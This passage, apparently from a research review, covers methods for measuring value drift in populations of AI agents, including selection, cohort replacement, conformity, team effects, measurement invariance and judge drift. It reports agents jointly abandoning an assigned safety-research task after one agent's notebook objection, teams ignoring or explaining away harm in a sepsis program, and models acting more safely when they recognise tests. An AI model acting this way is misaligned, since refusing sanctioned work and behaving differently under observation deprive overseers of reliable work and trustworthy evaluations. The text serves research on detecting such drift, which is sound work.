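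Instances that the company shuts down have no score at wave 2, so their d(i) is a matter of convention. Okasha and Otsuka argue that, for a causal analysis, the right figure is the change these instances would have shown if they had left descendants. Biologists can't observe this, but a developer with saved states can restart the retired instances, give them similar work and test them. These tests matter most when the company shuts instances down because they have started to behave badly, since the survivors will then look stable even if instances in general are drifting quickly.

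### Teams that grow at different rates

Companies may copy whole teams as well as single agents. The covariance term in the Price equation then splits into a part between teams and a part within them. Biologists use this version of the equation to study altruism, which can help a group grow while putting the altruists at a disadvantage within it.

Suppose a company has two teams of ten agents each. In team A, eight agents tell customers about a product's faults, and in team B only two do. Customers prefer team A, so the company expands it more. Within each team, however, the agents that don't mention the faults close more sales, so the company copies them more often.

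| | Candid at wave 1 | Copies of each candid agent | Copies of each other agent | Candid at wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 8 of 10 (80%) | 3 | 4 | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| Team B | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 | 2 | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Both teams | 10 of 20 (50%) | | | 26 of 50 (52%) |

The number of copies includes the original. The share of candid agents falls in both teams but rises in the population, because team A, the more candid team, grows faster. In the equation, the between-team term is +0.084 and the within-team term is −0.064, which sum to the overall rise of 0.02. If the company stopped expanding team A faster than team B, only the decline within teams would remain, and a researcher who had looked only at the overall share would have had no warning of it.

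### New instances replacing old ones

Sociologists face the same problem when public opinion changes. Glenn Firebaugh divided a change in average opinion into individual change, in which people change their views, and cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place. His method needs only a separate sample of people at each survey and their years of birth, so researchers don't have to interview the same person twice.

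For AI instances, the date on which each one started can replace the year of birth. The researcher fits a regression that predicts an instance's score from the date of the wave and the instance's start date. If b₁ and b₂ are the two slopes, the change in the average is approximately

M(2) − M(1) ≈ b₁ × (time between waves) + b₂ × (change in the average start date)

Suppose the waves are six months apart and scores are on a ten-point scale. Suppose also that scores rise by 0.01 per month among instances with the same start date, and that instances that started one month later score 0.04 higher at any given wave. If the average start date has moved forward by five months, individual change raises the average score by 0.06 points and replacement raises it by 0.20. Replacement accounts for more than three quarters of the shift, and a panel that followed only the older instances would miss that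 part.

This method suits companies that start new agents from the bare weights, because those agents have no parent at wave 1 and do not fit the simple Price equation. Its main weakness is that it assumes straight-line trends. A sudden change to the standard instructions for new agents would produce a step instead, and the researcher should then compare agents started before the change with those started after it.

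Changes in membership seem to matter in at least one real population of AI agents, the social network Moltbook, where agents post, comment and vote. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) cites research that found some Moltbook communities became more uniform over time. An analysis of continuing members linked this to which agents joined and which stayed.

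### Selection among a model's own answers

Selection can also act on answers instead of instances. Developers sometimes have a model write several answers, let a judge choose the best, and train the model on those. A small experiment in 2026 used ideas from population genetics to forecast how a value would change as this process repeated. The experimenter first trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. The experimenter then measured the value again with separate prompts, which for insecure code were questions about the model's own coding habits.

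The forecast multiplied spread, the standard deviation of the value scores among the six answers, by agreement, the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. The product estimates how far the average score of the kept answers will be from the average of all six. For example, with a spread of 0.3 and an agreement of 0.5, the kept answers should score about 0.15 higher on average. If all six answers are equally risky, or if the judge's preferences are unrelated to risk, selection should not shift the average.

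Across 367 rounds, the product accounted for about 80% of the variance in the actual gaps. Using only measurements from the first round, the method predicted a run's final value with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. Most of the remaining error arose because the judge's agreement changed as the answers changed. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, this change in agreement raised the value in some runs and lowered it in others.

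The models were small and the loops short, so the accuracy may not carry over to commercial training. A company that trains on its agents' work can still use the principle, because it can measure spread and agreement before it updates the weights. Training on the selected answers then changes every instance that uses the new weights, including those whose own answers the judge rejected.

### Low drift rates and a large shift

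*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* reports few changes in individual personas but a large change in the population. The study gave about 1,200 personas the values of real respondents to the World Values Survey and had them discuss subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. Each persona took part in about six discussions on average and kept a summary of earlier ones. A judge model then rated the values each persona expressed on two axes. One ran from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values.

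| Model | Expressed the assigned values at the start | Drifted | Traditional and survival group, assigned | Same group at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 10.3% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 10.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 10.3% | 39.2% |

The rates of drift and of expressing the assigned values use the stricter of two scoring rules, which does not count a "balanced" rating as expressing a persona's assigned leaning. The drift rate compares a persona's first two conversations with its full history, while the growth of the traditional and survival group is measured from the survey profiles that the researchers assigned before the conversations began. Because these baselines differ, the figures do not show that a few drifting personas reshaped the whole population.

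Much of the growth must therefore come from personas that never adopted their assigned values. Even if every persona that drifted had joined the group that grew, drift would account for only 1.9 of the 8.1 percentage points of growth with GPT-4o, 3.9 of 26.9 with Gemini, and 6.4 of 28.9 with Gemma. The assigned and final values were also measured differently. Survey answers determined the assigned values, while a judge model inferred the final ones from conversation. People discussing unemployment benefits or fair prices for farmers will naturally talk about economic security, which the judge could easily classify as a survival value.

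The low drift rates may also understate change, because a persona's full history includes its first two conversations, so a change near the end would have less effect on the overall rating. A fairer test would have the judge rate the first two and last two conversations separately, then compare both the individual personas' ratings and the size of each group. Even then, a drift rate of 6.4% could be harmful. If all those personas moved into a group that started with 10% of the population, that group would grow by almost two thirds.

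### Movement without a common direction

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied Moltbook when the site had about 2.6 million registered agents. They used a language model to turn each post into a vector, so that posts with similar content had similar vectors. For each agent with at least ten posts, they compared the average vector of the earlier half with that of the later half. Most agents moved only modestly, those that posted most moved least, and the centre of the population stayed where it was.

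The agents also moved in different directions. Li and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between each agent's movement and the average movement of all agents was usually close to zero. Agents were as likely to move away from the centre of the site's content as towards it. Votes from other agents had no visible effect on what an agent posted next, and commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more like that post.

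A population can have a small common shift even when cosines are close to zero. Suppose 10,000 agents each move one unit in their own random direction and 0.1 units in a shared direction. Each agent's similarity to the shared direction will be only about 0.1, and most of its movement will look idiosyncratic. But when the movements are averaged, the random parts mostly cancel, leaving about 0.01 units, while the shared part remains at 0.1. To detect a population shift, researchers should therefore test the average movement as well as the typical agent's similarity to it.

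Both Moltbook studies measured language, not values. Kopteva tracked the site's collective language in April and May 2026, using samples of up to 750 posts, and found that successive samples lost much of their similarity within several hours. This probably reflects changing topics, since priorities are unlikely to change that fast. Vectors based on post content can also miss a change in values, because two posts about the same moral question may have similar vectors even if they reach opposite conclusions.

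### Group preferences that no member has alone

Interaction had a much stronger effect in controlled experiments. Ashery and colleagues (2025, summarised by Kopteva) found that populations of agents develop shared conventions and collective biases that are absent from individual behaviour. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a follow-up that used the "naming game", in which randomly paired agents each pick a word from a shared list and are both rewarded if the words match. Agents see only their own recent rounds and do not know that they belong to a larger group.

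Some populations amplified a slight preference their members already had. Others reliably settled on one of two words even though individual agents preferred neither, and some settled on the word their members liked less. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became almost certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

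A hypothetical case shows how agents with no initial preference can produce a biased group. Suppose new agents choose words A and B equally often. When two agents choose different words, the one that chose B switches to A 50% of the time, while the one that chose A switches to B 30% of the time. A therefore gains an average of 0.2 agents per mismatch, and the group drifts towards A. A survey of new agents would show no preference, because the bias is in how agents respond to a mismatch. To predict the group's choice, a researcher would also have to test agents with different recent histories.

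The naming game measures only word choice, and the choice has no moral importance. Its results show that tests of single instances can fail to predict a group's behavior, but not that a group's values can change in this way.

### Following the majority

Studies of conformity come closer to values. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) first had agents choose among arbitrary options. At each step, one agent saw the current choices of all the others and chose again. With 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in every simulation, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the research has since appeared in *Science Advances*, and that follow-up work suggests the same mechanism can lead models to adopt wrong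 answers and unsafe values.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions on subjects such as social justice and the environment. The balance of opinion is m = (Nₐ − N_b)/N, where Nₐ and N_b are the numbers of agents that support each opinion and N is the total. It is 1 when all support A, −1 when all support B, and 0 when they are evenly split. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent chooses A is close to

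P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The parameter β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and h is the agent's own leaning, which is positive if it favours A.

Suppose β is 2 and h, the agents' leaning toward A, is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time, and the group soon moves to almost complete agreement on A. But if more than about 60% of the agents start with B, conformity outweighs their own leaning, and the group usually settles at about 96% support for B, a solution of m = tanh[β(m + h)]. With the same β but h above about 0.27, the group would return to A from any starting point.

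Gemma 3 27B showed both outcomes. When 50 agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently moved towards self-identification, but when 90% started with biological sex classification, nearly all runs ended there. Every run on renewable energy versus fossil fuels ended with renewable energy. According to the fitted curves, a group could remain stuck on the opinion its members did not favour for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT.

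De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. Adding 35 such agents to a group of 50 reversed the majority on the gender question, and the majority stayed reversed after they were removed. On the energy question, even adding 225 had no lasting effect. The ordinary agents kept no memory of earlier steps and their weights did not change, so the effect could persist only through the current distribution of opinions.

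It is debatable whether this counts as value drift. An agent from the reversed group would return to its old leaning if a researcher tested it alone, and it would respond to any given majority exactly as before. Under the earlier distinction between responses and contexts, only the contexts have changed. But the agents create one another's contexts, so the change can last as long as the group does. A researcher should therefore test each agent both alone and with its group's current opinions in view. If its answers differ between waves only in the second test, the group's opinions have shifted without a change in the agent itself.

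The experiment measured stated opinions on subjects that involve values, and the agents gave up nothing by agreeing with the majority. The same limit applies to *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026), which covers more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. Discussion made their answers to mathematics questions more accurate, but often moved group opinion on political statements to the right. Neither result shows whether the agents would have made different choices in their work.

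### One objection in a shared notebook

A case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report does involve conduct. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, researchers had assigned several agents to find training data that could make a model misaligned without human reviewers noticing. The agents worked on their own and shared a notebook. One expressed discomfort about evading safety monitoring and recorded its objection in the notebook, and others then followed its example. About three days into the task, a human supervisor noticed that progress was slow and found out why.

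IT之家 says the agents collectively refused the task. thezvi lists the episode as a refusal to find "innovative" misalignment techniques, which suggests a narrower objection. Anthropic called the incident concerning and warned that such behaviour could cause more serious problems if it became widespread. The objection is not obviously a sign of bad values, since evading safety monitoring would usually be wrong and the agents may have underweighted the purpose of the research. But it is worrying that one agent's decision changed a whole group's work for days before anyone noticed.

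In this case the note spread rather than the agent that wrote it, and like the notes that overworked agents left for their successors, it could influence any instance that read it. But the agents may all have had the same reservations from the start, and the note may only have prompted them to act. A researcher could test this by giving the task to fresh instances, half with the note and half with a neutral note of similar length. If 80% of the instances with the original note object and 5% of those with the neutral note do, the original note causes most of the objections. Deleting it from the notebook and repeating the test with the original agents would show whether the effect lasts without it.

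### Teams that act worse than their members

A group of agents can also behave worse than a single agent without any agent persuading another. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on 12 tasks, groups of agents achieved business goals better than single agents but were less aligned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why groups were less aligned.

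In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost 4,000 dollars, discharge cost 500 dollars, and a missed case was fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than 1,000 dollars per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how to trade lives against money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least 1,445 dollars.

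The job was done either by a single agent or by a team, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers that ran on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not consistently have larger gaps, as Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task.

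Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test whether the finished program was safe. When they discovered harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document of safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of meeting them. This brought the teams back to about the level of single agents.

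Nothing in this experiment suggests that the agents' values had changed. The single agents and the teams used the same weights, and dividing responsibility differently was enough to restore the safer behaviour. If a company moved its agents from solo work into teams between two waves, a behavioural test of their output could show a large decline in safe behaviour without any drift in values.

Comparing an experienced team with a fresh instance working alone would not separate the effects of experience from those of teamwork. The researcher needs a fresh team, made up of new instances with empty memories in the same roles. Suppose an experienced team writes a program that catches 50% of sepsis cases, a fresh team's program catches 55%, and a fresh agent working alone writes one that catches 90%. Most of the 40-point shortfall comes from the way the team divides its work, and at most five points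 could come from the agents' experience. Testing each experienced agent alone on the whole task would then show whether any of those five points remain.

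## Whether the measures agree and keep their meaning over time

An agent might say it values candour less than before and still report every defect it finds. Its activations might shift while its answers and choices stay the same. To interpret such results, a researcher needs to know how well surveys, behavioural tests and activation readings normally agree, and whether a score means the same thing in both waves of measurement.

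### Stated values and choices

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three questionnaires written for people, on sexism, racism and moral values, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in related tasks. For sexism, the researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women, and looked for gender stereotypes in the wording. For racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black people moving to large American cities. For moral values, they had the models give advice on dilemmas such as whether to stand up to an authority figure.

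The questionnaire scores were related to one another much as they are in people. Models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism, with a rank correlation of 0.47. But the scores did not predict how models behaved in the tasks. Models with lower scores for sexism and racism tended to show more of both, and the correlations for moral values were at best weakly positive. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low for sexism but filled women's reference letters with words about warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can count against women in hiring. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women may trigger a model's safety training when a request for a letter does not. The comparison included only 16 models, so correlations weaker than about 0.5 in either direction are not statistically significant and could be chance. Still, if the questionnaire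 measured the same thing as the tasks, the correlations should have been clearly positive.

Political leaning also depends on the test. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss election questionnaire and had them vote on 48 real Swiss referenda. Barmettler ordered six parties from left to right and calculated how each model's agreement with them changed along that order. For the eight models in the main comparison, the average correlation was −0.77 on the questionnaire, which means they agreed more with parties on the left. On the referenda it was +0.34, and five of the eight agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes. Two models seemed to oppose change of any kind, with Grok voting yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight.

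Part of the difference may come from the format. The questionnaire allowed four answers and included arguments for and against, while the main referendum test allowed only yes or no and gave a short summary. Some models may also have memorized the results. GPT-5.4 sided with the majority on 97.9% of the proposals, which dated from 2021 to 2026. A model that copied the winning side would often look centrist. A vote in a prompt is still a stated opinion, because it has no consequences.

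*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) reports a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions, but its main figures make the gap look larger than it is. The researchers asked models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 settings, then had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. In the setting of health in Nigeria, for example, GPT-4o mini disagreed with social power as a value but chose the action that expressed it. The models' overall F1 scores for agreement between the two tasks ranged from 0.18 to 0.56 out of 1. These scores depend on how well the tasks match on the values a model rejects. The models rejected only 20% to 30% of values, so guessing would score about 0.3.

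The two answers contradicted each other in only 14% to 19% of cases. If the answers were unrelated, and the models rejected a quarter of the values in each task, the rate would be 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 38%. The usual direction of the contradictions differed between models. In 903 of Claude Sonnet 4's 1,106 contradictions, the model endorsed a value and then chose against it, while in 1,385 of GPT-3.5's 1,421, it rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. However, choosing between two written descriptions is much like answering a questionnaire, so stated values may match real conduct less closely than they matched these choices.

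These studies test whether a high score on one measure goes with a high score on another. For drift, it matters more whether the scores change together. Suppose an agent rates its own candour at 9 out of 10 but mentions defects in only 60% of its reports. If the rating later falls to 7 and the share to 45%, both measures show a decline even though they never matched. Conversely, measures that match at the first wave may respond differently to a later change, as stated positions and behaviour did in the debates that Geng and colleagues staged.

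### When a preference has a price

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) found better agreement in some models. They asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then let each model explore a virtual building with four rooms of letters to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. In some sessions, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and the criticism room two. In others, the criticism room paid 20 coins and the favourite room two. Each model had ten sessions under each set of rules.

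The table shows the average share of letters that each model read in its favourite room. A model with no preference would read about 25% there.

| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Criticism pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42.0% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Opus 4's choices matched its stated interests under all three sets of rules. Sonnet 4's clearly matched only when no coins were involved, and 3.7 Sonnet's never clearly matched. The coins are hard to interpret, because nobody gave the models a reason to want them and Opus 4 often misjudged how many it had left. Sonnet 4 kept saying it preferred philosophical topics even as it spent more time in the room that paid best. If a company introduced a bonus like this between two waves of measurement, a behavioural test could show a large change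 while a survey showed none, even though the agent's priorities might not have changed.

### Activations and behaviour

Sun and Zhang's steering experiments gave mixed evidence on whether activations and choices agree. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests this more directly by creating changes of known strength. Kaplan trained copies of two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan then asked each copy whether it would accept more resources or access than its task needed, and asked it for advice on new medical questions. Kaplan also used code from Nghiem and colleagues to measure seven traits in the activations. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers, so Kaplan tested it with reasoning on and off.

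The table shows the results for Qwen. The first two measures are changes relative to a copy trained only on correct answers. "Self-interest" is the percentage-point drop in how often the model declined the extra resources or access.

| Harmful share of training | Power-seeking in activations, % of full shift | Self-interest, reasoning off | Self-interest, reasoning on | Harmful advice, reasoning off | Harmful advice, reasoning on |
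|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 4.7 | 0.0 | 8% | 0% |
| 50% | 49% | 15.0 | 0.9 | 25% | 0% |
| 75% | 71% | 30.4 | 1.2 | 42% | 2% |
| 90% | 94% | 36.1 | 8.7 | 51% | 4% |
| 100% | 100% | 42.9 | 12.1 | 54% | 7% |

When reasoning was off, the activations, stated intentions and medical advice all changed together. When it was on, the answers hardly changed until 90% of the training examples were harmful, although the activations had already shifted most of the way. Kaplan read the activations before any reasoning, so they reflect a tendency that reasoning mostly kept out of the answers. When 75% of the examples were harmful, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four fifths of the self-interest shift. Companies often shorten reasoning or turn it off to save money, so a study of drift should test agents both with their usual settings and with reasoning off.

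The activations also responded to harmless changes. Training on correct medical advice alone shifted Qwen's power-seeking score about twice as much as the harmful answers shifted it further, but did not make the model's answers more self-interested. A shift in activations is therefore good evidence that something in the model changed, but not that the trait named by the score changed.

Kaplan's method could help with long-running agents too. A researcher could plant increasing numbers of memories that argue for cutting corners and see how many it takes to change each measure. If the survey score changes after five such memories and the behavioural score only after fifty, an unchanged behavioural score does not rule out moderate value drift.

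### True change, recalibration and redefinition

Even a measure that agrees with the others at the first wave can change its meaning by the second. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* gives the example of a person who rated their chronic pain at 7 out of 10 before having a kidney stone and at 5 afterwards. The chronic pain was the same, but the kidney stone had changed their idea of severe pain.

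*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the theory of such changes to 1976, when Golembiewski and colleagues distinguished three kinds of change in studies of organisations:

- True change, which they called alpha change. The respondent has changed, and the scale means what it did before.
- Recalibration, or beta change. The respondent uses the numbers differently, as the person with chronic pain did.
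- Redefinition, or gamma change. The respondent now understands the concept differently. An agent might once have taken honesty to mean not stating falsehoods, and later decide that it also means volunteering bad news.

A simple equation shows how these get mixed up. Let η(t) be the trait at wave t, and let an item's expected score be

y(t) = ν(t) + λ(t) η(t)

Here ν is the score the item would get if the trait were zero, and λ is how strongly the score responds to the trait. The change in the score between waves is then

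y(2) − y(1) = [ν(2) − ν(1)] + [λ(2) − λ(1)] η(2) + λ(1) [η(2) − η(1)]

Only the last part is true change. The other two are zero if ν and λ stay the same, as measurement invariance requires. Recalibration changes ν, and also λ if the respondent stretches or compresses the scale. After a redefinition, η stands for something else, so the equation no longer compares the same quantity over time.

Psychologists usually test invariance in steps, as in *Self-transcendent emotions and global identity in the context of a global threat*. They check whether the same items still belong together, then whether each item's loading (λ) is the same at both waves, and then whether each item's intercept (ν) is the same. Lin says researchers may need such tests before treating a difference between model versions as a difference in a psychological trait.

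The tests rely on how items vary together across respondents. Fresh AI instances with the same prompt differ only by chance, so they don't provide the systematic variation the tests need. A population of agents with different memories is more suitable, but only if their true scores differ enough to be distinguished from noise.

### Using an anchor item

An anchor item is one whose true answer should stay the same. Suppose that at every wave, an agent rates its own candour and that of a shop clerk in a written story who mentions a defect only when a customer asks. The story never changes, so a change in the clerk's rating suggests that the agent is using a different standard.

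| | Agent's own candour | Clerk's candour | Own change minus clerk's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 8 | 5 | |
| Wave 2, stricter standard only | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Wave 2, real decline only | 6 | 5 | −2 |
| Wave 2, stricter standard and a real rise | 8 | 3 | +2 |

An agent that has spent months with unusually frank auditors might produce the result in the second row. Without the anchor, the researcher would report a two-point decline in candour. In the last row, the survey alone would show no change, but the agent has become more candid by its own original standard.

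The subtraction works only if the new standard affects both ratings equally, but an agent might become stricter about clerks while staying lenient about itself. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* lists this equal effect among the assumptions behind such anchors, called vignettes, and adds that ratings can change for irrelevant reasons if a story is far from the respondent's experience. A story about an AI agent's work would therefore probably be a better anchor than one about a shop clerk.

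Researchers can also use the other items in a questionnaire as anchors. *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* reports that, after treatment, patients' answers to a question about cutting down on work or other activities improved relative to their answers to related questions. The researchers interpreted this as recalibration of that item. This approach assumes that most items have not shifted. If most have shifted in the same way, the few unchanged items will look like the ones that shifted.

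Detecting redefinition requires several different anchors. An agent that has come to see omissions as dishonest might give the same rating as before to a clerk who lies, but a much lower one to a clerk who stays silent. Researchers who used only a story about a lie would miss this change. Adding a story about an omission would show them which part of the concept had changed.

A developer with saved states can also check whether an agent's rating standard has changed. In 1979 Howard and colleagues studied a course meant to reduce dogmatism, after which participants rated themselves as more dogmatic. They proposed asking people after a course to rate how they had been before it, so that both ratings would use the same standard. People have to answer from memory, but an AI agent can read a transcript of what it did. Suppose the wave 1 agent rates a transcript of its own work at 8 for candour,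 and the wave 2 agent rates its own recent work at 6. If the wave 2 agent also gives the old transcript 6, its standard has changed and its conduct probably hasn't. If it gives the old transcript 8, its standard hasn't changed and its conduct has become less candid. The two transcripts should cover similar tasks, and the agent shouldn't know which is more recent.

### Survey questions in the training data

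An updated model may have been trained on text that contains the survey, because researchers publish their questions and other people discuss which answers are good and how earlier models replied. The model could then give better answers without acting any differently. Fresh-instance controls can't detect this, because they use the new weights too. Comparison with archived copies of the old weights would show that the update caused the change, but not whether it changed the model's values or only its knowledge of the survey.

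A partial solution is to keep some questions private. If, after an update, scores for candour rise by 1.0 points on the published questions but by only 0.2 on private questions of the same kind, most of the rise on the published questions probably comes from exposure to them. Rewording published questions is easier but less effective. When Jung and colleagues did this, most models answered the new versions about as consistently as people did, which suggests that they were not just repeating memorised answers to exact sentences. But a model that has learned which answer people approve of can still give that answer when the question is reworded.

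Private questions also become less useful over time. At each wave, researchers send them to the company that runs the model, which may train on them. Outside researchers should therefore ask how the company uses their data, and add some new private questions at each wave.

### Judges that change

Researchers often use a language model to score transcripts, and the company behind that model may update it. Kaplan argues that a judge does not have to be perfect or more capable than the model it scores, because its errors cancel if it makes the same ones before and after a change. This is true of errors that add the same amount at both waves, but other errors alter the size of the change. Let p be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of these that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful. The measured share is then

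measured = f + (s − f) p

If s and f stay the same, the measured change is (s − f) times the true change. In one check, Kaplan's judge caught 77% of harmful medical answers (s = 0.77) and flagged no harmless ones (f = 0). At those rates, a rise in harmful answers from 20% to 30% would be measured as a rise from 15.4% to 23.1%, which is in the right direction but is 7.7 points instead of 10.

Updating the judge can change the measured share of harmful answers even when the true share has not changed. If the true share stays at 20% and the new judge catches 95% of harmful answers, the measured share rises from 15.4% to 19%. Rescoring the saved answers from wave 1 with the new judge removes this error, but using an open model as the judge and keeping a copy of its weights is safer still.

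Even a judge with fixed weights can lose accuracy if the agent changes its style. Suppose harmful answers rise from 20% to 30% but become more subtle, so that the judge catches only half of them. The measured share falls from 15.4% to 15%, and a serious deterioration looks like a slight improvement. To detect this, people should label a sample of new transcripts at every wave, not just at the start of the study, and compare their labels with the judge's.

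### Directions computed on old weights

As long as an instance's weights are frozen, a persona direction involves the same calculation at every wave. After the weights are updated, the researcher can keep the old direction or extract a new one from the new weights, but either choice can mislead.

Suppose activations consist of two numbers. Before an update, altruistic answers average (10, 0), selfish answers average (0, 0) and an agent's responses average (6, 0), so the agent is 60% of the way from selfish to altruistic. An update that changes only how the model represents altruism might move the altruistic average to (6, 8) and the agent's to (3.6, 4.8). The agent is still 60% of the way, but measured along the old direction it scores only 36%.

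Another update might make all the model's answers less generous, including those it gives when told to be altruistic. The altruistic average falls to (5, 0) and the agent's to (3, 0). Measured along the old direction, the agent correctly falls to 30%. But if the researcher extracts a new direction from new answers and measures the agent's position between the new averages, the agent is still at 60%, because the altruistic average it is measured against has fallen too.

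A compromise is to save the original altruistic and selfish answers and run them through the new weights. This gives the right result in both cases if the less generous model still processes the old answers as it did before.

| | Old direction | New direction, new answers | New direction, saved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Altruism has a new representation | 36% | 60% | 60% |
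| Model is less generous throughout | 30% | 60% | 30% |

The saved texts can't represent forms of selfishness that did not appear in the original answers, such as hoarding computing time. The researcher should therefore check after each update that the direction still predicts choices.

How well the old direction still works probably depends on the size of the update. Kaplan cites research finding that additional training mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features, instead of creating new ones. That suggests old directions could still work after minor updates. But Kaplan's own results on correct medical advice show that even harmless training can move a score a long way. A researcher who keeps the old direction should therefore compare the update with a harmless one of similar size. The old direction can't be used at all on a new model whose vectors have a different number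 of dimensions.

### Models that recognise tests

All these checks assume that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which frontier models could distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use at rates well above chance. When researchers strengthened or weakened this awareness inside models, safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the effect varied by model.

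Anthropic looked for awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos Preview with a tool that describes activations in plain language. About 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits showed signs that it thought it was being tested, compared with about 0.3% in real coding sessions at Anthropic. In most of the audit turns with these signs, the model did not say that it thought so. In one scenario, the model was a shopping assistant for an illegal market and refused to help buy highly enriched uranium. Its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, but the tool's description of its activations characterized the situation as a safety evaluation.

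Anthropic suppressed the directions related to awareness in an earlier version of the model to see whether awareness affected behaviour. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The estimates of awareness are uncertain because the plain-language tool agreed only weakly with a second internal measure.

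Kaplan's test questions also looked artificial, with an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. But the self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others. This is reassuring about drift that a model isn't trying to hide, but as Kaplan acknowledges, it is no evidence about drift that a model hides.

Comparisons between waves can be seriously misleading if an agent becomes better at recognising tests, though a constant level of recognition may do little harm. Suppose an agent acts safely in 95% of the tests it recognises and in 80% of all other situations, including its work. If it recognises 20% of the tests at wave 1 and 60% at wave 2, its measured safety rises from 83% to 89%, although its conduct at work has not changed. Even if the 80% rate falls to 70% by wave 2, measured safety still rises, to 85%.

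Testing more instances doesn't average out this shared wave error, because instances with the same weights have learned the same cues and tend to recognise the same tests. Fresh-instance controls remove the error only if they recognise the test as often as the working agents do. But an agent that remembers months of real customers may spot an invented one much more easily than a fresh instance would.

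### Partial remedies

The most direct remedy is to score agents' real work, which they have little reason to mistake for a test. But the mix of tasks changes between waves, and situations that reveal an agent's priorities, such as finding an unguarded password, may be rare. Researchers can partly avoid these problems by copying agents in the middle of real tasks and letting the copies continue, as Anthropic did with coding sessions to test for destructive actions. Adding a temptation to the copied task makes the test more informative, but also easier for the agent to recognise.

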